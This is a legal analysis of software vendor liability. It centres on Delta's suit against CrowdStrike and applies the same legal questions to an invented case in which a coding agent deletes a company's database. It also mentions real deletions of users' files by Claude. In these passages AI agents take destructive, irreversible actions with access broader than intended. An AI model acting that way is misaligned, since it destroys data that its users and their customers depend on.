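Delta argues that CrowdStrike skipped precautions that would have cost almost nothing. It alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike could also have sent the update to 1% of machines first, and it had no way to reverse the update once it was out. Delta says it received the update even though it had turned automatic updates off.

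CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025). American and United were almost back to normal within three days. This comparative fault argument threatens Delta's claim because Georgia awards nothing to a claimant who bears half the blame or more. The vendor of a coding agent could similarly argue that a company turned a few hours' disruption into a $2 million loss by not keeping a separate backup.

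### What the judge decided in May 2025

CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to NBC Philadelphia, it argued that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a series of torts to get around the contract. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let most of the suit continue.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Continues | Delta alleged that testing on one computer would have caught the error |
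| Computer trespass | Continues | Delta alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly made a change Delta had opted out of |
| Fraud | Continues in part | The judge rejected it for statements made before the contract of 30 June 2022 |
| Product liability and unfair business practices | Gone | Delta withdrew both before the ruling |

The press disagreed about who had won. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the whole fraud claim. But in the passage it quotes, the judge rejects only the part based on statements made before the contract. Both Stempel and ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* (2025) report that a narrower fraud claim survived. The surviving claim concerns a promise in the contract that CrowdStrike would not introduce an unauthorised "back door" into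 Delta's computers.

Ellerbe did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been negligent, grossly or otherwise, and Delta still has to prove its allegations. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Georgia's test is especially lenient to claimants, because a judge can't dismiss a claim unless it is certain to fail.

The judge mentioned one piece of evidence that should concern vendors who discuss their failures publicly. While accepting a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference, CrowdStrike's president had said that the company did something "horribly wrong".

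CrowdStrike may owe very little even if it loses. In a letter reported in Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put its liability at less than $10 million, or under 2% of what Delta says it lost. After the ruling, he predicted that the contract would cap any damages at "single-digit millions". Transportation Today also interprets the order as supporting limited damages, but the passages it quotes are about the economic loss rule and don't decide whether proof of gross negligence would defeat the cap.

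In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that the case was still in discovery, the stage at which each side obtains the other's evidence, and that it couldn't estimate its possible losses. The court appears not to have ruled on gross negligence or the cap by early December.

### Three definitions of gross negligence

Georgia's code defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight diligence, which is the care that any person of common sense, "however inattentive," would take. Delta's complaint repeats this wording almost exactly. The single-computer test is central to the complaint because even a careless software company might be expected to run its software on one computer before releasing it worldwide.

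New York requires something closer to deliberate wrongdoing. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm-monitoring firm disregarded signals during a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper, apparently believing after a muddled phone call that the system was out of service. The firm's contract limited its liability. New York's highest court held that to overcome such a limit, a customer must show conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" or reckless indifference to the rights of others. It left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher's conduct met that standard.

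In two later New York decisions, the difference between ordinary and gross negligence was whether the alarm company knew about the particular fault. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), burglars entered a gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had not wired, and the court called that ordinary negligence at most. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), the bank alleged that its alarm companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning and had done nothing. The court accepted that as an allegation of gross negligence.

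California's definition of gross negligence comes from *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). A 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after the counsellor watching her briefly looked away. Her mother had signed a release of liability. The California Supreme Court defined gross negligence as a "want of even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct", and held that a release generally can't cover it. The "or" helps claimants, because a jury could find a vendor grossly negligent for departing far enough from normal practice, even if it took some care.

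No court has applied any of these definitions to a deletion by an agent, so the table contains predictions.

| Fact | Whose omission or act | Georgia | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation before an irreversible deletion | Agent maker or cloud host | Arguable | Probably ordinary negligence | Arguable if competitors ask first |
| Customers had asked for narrower credentials | Cloud host | Arguable | Arguable only if the host also knew of earlier losses | Arguable |
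| Approval prompts turned off | Engineer | Weak | Weak | Weak, but better if the agent could reach live data |
| No separate backup | Company | Arguable | Weak unless the company knew its backups were exposed | Arguable |

A claimant would naturally point to the missing confirmation step, but it would be hard to show that omitting it was an extreme departure from normal practice. Most cloud hosts carry out a deletion sent by a program as soon as it arrives. An agent maker has an even stronger defense if its product asks for approval until the customer switches that off, since the maker plainly took some care. The company that lost the data would have a better chance if the maker had advertised a guardrail against destructive commands, knew that it didn't work and kept selling it. Those facts would resemble *Abacus* and might also support a fraud claim.

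New York courts look for evidence of what a host knew, and customers' requests for narrower credentials are such evidence. But every software company has a long list of features that customers want, and not building one of them is not reckless in itself. A request from a customer who reported nearly losing a database because of broad credentials would be much stronger evidence than fifty from customers who only thought narrower ones would be nice to have.

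The disabled prompts and the missing backup are the company's own faults, so they can't help it recover more than a vendor's liability cap allows. But the company probably has a cap in its contract with its own customers, who could cite these faults to try to get past it. Disabling the prompts is the weaker evidence of gross negligence, because so many people do it. A software company that stored other people's records in late 2026 and kept every copy where one command could reach it would be more exposed.

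Learned Hand's formula can help an expert explain how extreme a departure from ordinary care was. In the figures invented for PocketOS, narrowing the credentials cost $3,000 and saved $45,000 a year in expected losses, a ratio of 15 to 1. No court treats such a ratio as the test for gross negligence, but a jury will probably react differently to 15 to 1 than to 1.2 to 1.

### What vendors' contracts provide

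The $60,000 cap in the example is ordinary. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement has long limited Amazon's liability to what the customer paid for the service at issue in the twelve months before the claim arose. It also makes customers responsible for securing and backing up their own content, which Amazon can cite in response to almost any complaint about a deletion. Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, also limited liability to twelve months of fees and excluded indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. Anysphere's terms for Cursor are broadly similar and make users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for the risk of relying on them.

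The cap limits the total damages, while the exclusion of indirect or consequential loss removes whole categories of damage before the cap applies. If a company lost $2 million, of which $1.9 million came from interrupted business, only $100,000 might count towards the cap. CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta contains both kinds of clause, and most of Delta's claim is for lost revenue and the expense of disruption to its operations.

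Some contracts make their own exceptions to the liability cap, as OpenAI's 2023 business terms did for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer with such a clause can ask a court to apply the contract rather than override it, so a company negotiating with a vendor should ask for one. Small customers who click through standard terms can rarely negotiate.

The model developer often has no contract with the company, because the agent maker bought the model. The developer then has no liability cap of its own with the company, but the agent maker's cap may still protect it. Vendors' terms often extend their liability limits to affiliates and licensors, and a model developer would argue that it was one of these.

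### When gross negligence defeats a cap

Courts have been readier to strike down a clause that excuses a vendor entirely than one that limits what it pays. Under *Sommer*, gross negligence overrides a clause that removes liability or limits it to a nominal sum. New York's highest court confirmed this in 2020, in a group of cases about mortgage securities, but said that in a contract claim it will generally enforce other limits on remedies, even if the defendant was grossly negligent.

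A New York court could decide either way whether $60,000 is a token amount. It looks like one because it is 3% of the company's loss, but the agent maker would call it a full refund because it is every dollar the company ever paid. The company would have to prove reckless indifference before the court considered the question.

California law may be more favourable to the company. *Santa Barbara* concerned a complete release, but in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, even if the victim can still recover some money. The company would argue that a cap on damages for gross negligence should be unenforceable for similar reasons. The maker would reply that the case concerned deliberate harm, and that the court left businesses free to limit damages for a plain breach of contract. Georgia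 courts also generally refuse to let a party contract out of liability for its own gross negligence, which is why Delta pleaded it. Carlinsky's confidence about "single-digit millions" may therefore be misplaced.

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a vendor that uses its own standard terms to show that a limit on its liability is reasonable, and the customer needn't prove gross negligence. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate how many people would pay its local tax, so it set the tax too low. The council claimed about £1.3 million against a cap of £100,000. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the vendor was much the stronger party and carried £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software vendor's cap because both sides were experienced businesses that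 had negotiated the price with the risk in mind. If English law governs its contract, a small firm that clicked "accept" on a coding agent's terms looks more like the council than like Watford.

German law is stricter. A vendor can't use standard terms to escape liability for gross negligence, and German courts apply largely the same rule when the customer is another business.

If the agent maker owes $600,000 and proof of gross negligence removes the $60,000 cap, the company gains $540,000. To get it, the company would have to pay lawyers and experts to prove gross negligence. The agent maker would have strong reason to fight, because if it lost, its other customers would learn that their caps can be broken too. A company with a $2 million loss might sensibly accept the $60,000. Delta has half a billion dollars at stake, so it doesn't have the same reason to stop.

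### The economic loss rule

Gross negligence is a tort, so the economic loss rule may bar a claim for purely financial loss no matter how careless the defendant was. The justification for the rule depends on whether the parties have a contract with each other.

Parties to a contract can decide in advance who will bear a loss, and the price presumably reflects that decision. If the customer could sue in negligence whenever it disliked the result, the cap would give the vendor little protection. Ellerbe took this view in Delta's case. She described both companies as successful and sophisticated, said they could have contracted out of the rule, and thought Delta's reading would "eviscerate" it.

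Delta's tort claims still went ahead, presumably because the judge considered that they rested on duties outside the contract. Computer trespass is the clearest example, because a Georgia statute creates it. That claim would be of little use after an agent deletes data, because the statute requires a person to have used a computer knowing that they had no authority to. The engineer in the example had permission to run the agent and did not know which credential it would pick up.

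Courts worry that liability to strangers would have no end. If a barge knocks out a bridge, every shop on the far bank loses a day's trade. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller. The people who had hired the ship lost money because they couldn't use it, but the US Supreme Court refused to compensate them because the propeller belonged to somebody else.

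There are several exceptions. One is for careless statements, which is how Jake Moffatt recovered the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. Another applies when the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant in particular. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for finishing work late, although the landlord had hired him, because the work was on the restaurant's premises and the harm was easy to foresee. The court has been careful since then, and in 2019 it refused to compensate businesses near Los Angeles that had lost trade when a huge gas leak emptied the neighbourhood.

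*Sommer* adds another exception, for duties that the law imposes because of what the service protects. The court let the skyscraper's owner sue the alarm company in tort despite their contract, because fire alarms matter to the public and the harm came in an "abrupt, cataclysmic occurrence" rather than as a gradual disappointment with the service. A nine-second deletion is also abrupt, but *Sommer* involved a fire, and a court is more likely to see a company that lost its booking records as a customer that didn't get what it paid for, which is a contract claim.

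### Whether deleted data is damaged property

The rule applies only to purely financial loss, so a claimant whose property was damaged can avoid it. A company that lost data therefore has a strong reason to argue that a database is property and that deleting it is damage. American courts have disagreed on this, mostly in disputes about what an insurance policy covers.

In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power failure wiped programming from a distributor's computers but left the machines working. A federal court in Arizona held that "physical damage" included loss of use and function, and made the insurer pay. In *Landmark American Insurance v. Gulf Coast Analytical Laboratories* (2012), a federal court in Louisiana went further. It reasoned that data takes up space on a disk and makes physical things happen, so a laboratory that had lost its test results had suffered a physical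 loss.

The facts of *Ward General Insurance v. Employers Fire* (2003) are closer to an agent's deletion. Somebody made a mistake while updating a company's database, the system crashed and the data was lost. The California Court of Appeal rejected the company's insurance claim for "direct physical loss" because information has no physical existence. In the same year a federal appeals court held that America Online's insurer didn't have to defend it against customers who said its software had damaged their data and programs, because these were not tangible property. In 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court took a similar view of software in a case about a ransomware attack.

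An insurance case is only a rough guide, since a court interpreting "physical loss" in a policy isn't deciding what counts as damage in tort. Standard business liability policies have said since the early 2000s that electronic data isn't tangible property, which suggests that insurers thought some courts might otherwise hold that it was. The few tort decisions are also divided. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that electronic records can be the subject of conversion, the tort of wrongfully taking control of another person's property, and saw no reason to treat them differently from paper records. But conversion requires an intentional act. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Missouri law rejected a pharmacy's negligence claim over data it lost when its computer system failed, treating the loss as economic.

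*Thyroff* has the better reasoning. An engineer who carelessly burned a filing cabinet full of customer records would clearly have damaged property, and deleting the same records leaves the company at least as badly off. The counterargument is that a company owns its paper files, but the disks holding its cloud database belong to the host. This has caused difficulty even where courts are friendly to claimants. In 1995 a German appeal court in Karlsruhe treated the erasure of data as damage to the owner's storage device. That approach worked well when people kept data on their own machines, but a company that rents its storage doesn't own the device. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that a database can't be physically possessed, though a 2025 statute has since confirmed that some digital things can be property without being physical.

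A company can strengthen its position by separating its losses. The cost of re-entering or recovering records looks like a repair cost, and a court that accepts data as property should allow it. Sales lost while the system was down look purely financial unless they follow from the property damage, in which case the company can usually claim them too. A ruling on whether data is property could therefore determine whether the company can claim most of the $2 million, before the cap applies.

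### Customers who have no contract with the vendor

A liability cap in the contract between the company and the agent maker doesn't normally bind the company's customers, who never agreed to it. But to sue the agent maker for negligence, they have to show that it owed them a duty of care. Recent American decisions on this question conflict, and they mainly involve stolen or leaked data.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the records of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group. The state's Supreme Court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care of it, and that the economic loss rule didn't bar the claim because the duty didn't come from a contract. But a year later, in *Department of Labor v. McConnell*, Georgia's Supreme Court refused to recognise a general duty to protect personal information. In that case, a state employee had emailed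 a spreadsheet with the details of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients.

Even *Dittman* is more useful against the company than against the agent maker, because the company collected the records. The litigation over Blackbaud comes closer to a claim against a vendor. Blackbaud hosts donor databases for charities, schools and hospitals, and in 2020 criminals copied data from its systems. The donors had dealt with the charities and had no contract with Blackbaud, but in 2021 a federal judge in South Carolina let them pursue it for negligence and gross negligence. Like Ellerbe's, that was a ruling on the pleadings. It also concerned a firm that held the data itself, which is true of a cloud host but mostly not of an agent maker whose software was in the database for nine seconds.

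Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike over the outage at issue in Delta's suit, but in June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed their claims because federal airline law displaces state claims of this kind. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026 in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026). The dismissal had little to do with negligence, and federal airline law wouldn't block claims by customers of an ordinary software company, so they can infer little from the decision about their own chances.

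### Why the new EU directive leaves businesses out

European law will soon resolve the property question directly, though only for private individuals. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. The losses it covers include the "destruction or corruption of data". A manufacturer can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the one in the example would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

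The invented company can't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded. Other property is excluded only if it is used *exclusively* for work, whereas data is excluded if its owner uses it for work at all. Somebody who uses a laptop for both work and family life can therefore claim for the laptop, but not for data they use for both. According to the preamble, lawmakers wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. That isn't a very principled reason, but businesses can at least negotiate contracts and buy insurance, which most individuals don't do.

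Two of the deletions by Claude that made the news in 2026 would fall on opposite sides of this line if they had happened in Europe and involved a product the directive covers. Nick Davidov's family photos are private data, but William Baude's lecture notes are not, even if he wrote them at home. Neither man would receive much compensation in practice, because both got their files back and, according to the preamble, a victim who can restore the data free of charge hasn't necessarily lost anything.

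The case is harder when a company stores private data for other people. If an agent deletes a photo-sharing service's database, the photos are private to the families who took them but professional to the company that hosts them. The directive's purpose suggests classifying the data by who is making the claim, which would let the families sue the agent's manufacturer. They would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, and the manufacturer would point out that somebody had turned off the prompts.

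In the invented example, the company will probably collect no more than $60,000 from the agent maker. The maker supplied approval prompts and the engineer disabled them, so gross negligence would be hard to prove in Georgia or California and harder still in New York. The $60,000 cap doesn't bind the customers, but to recover their $1 million from the maker they would need a court to recognise a duty to people outside the contract, and either to treat deleted records as damaged property or to make an exception to the economic loss rule. They have a much better claim against the company. If the company's terms cap that claim, the customers would try to break the cap by citing the company's best-known failings, the exposed credential and the backups within the agent's reach.
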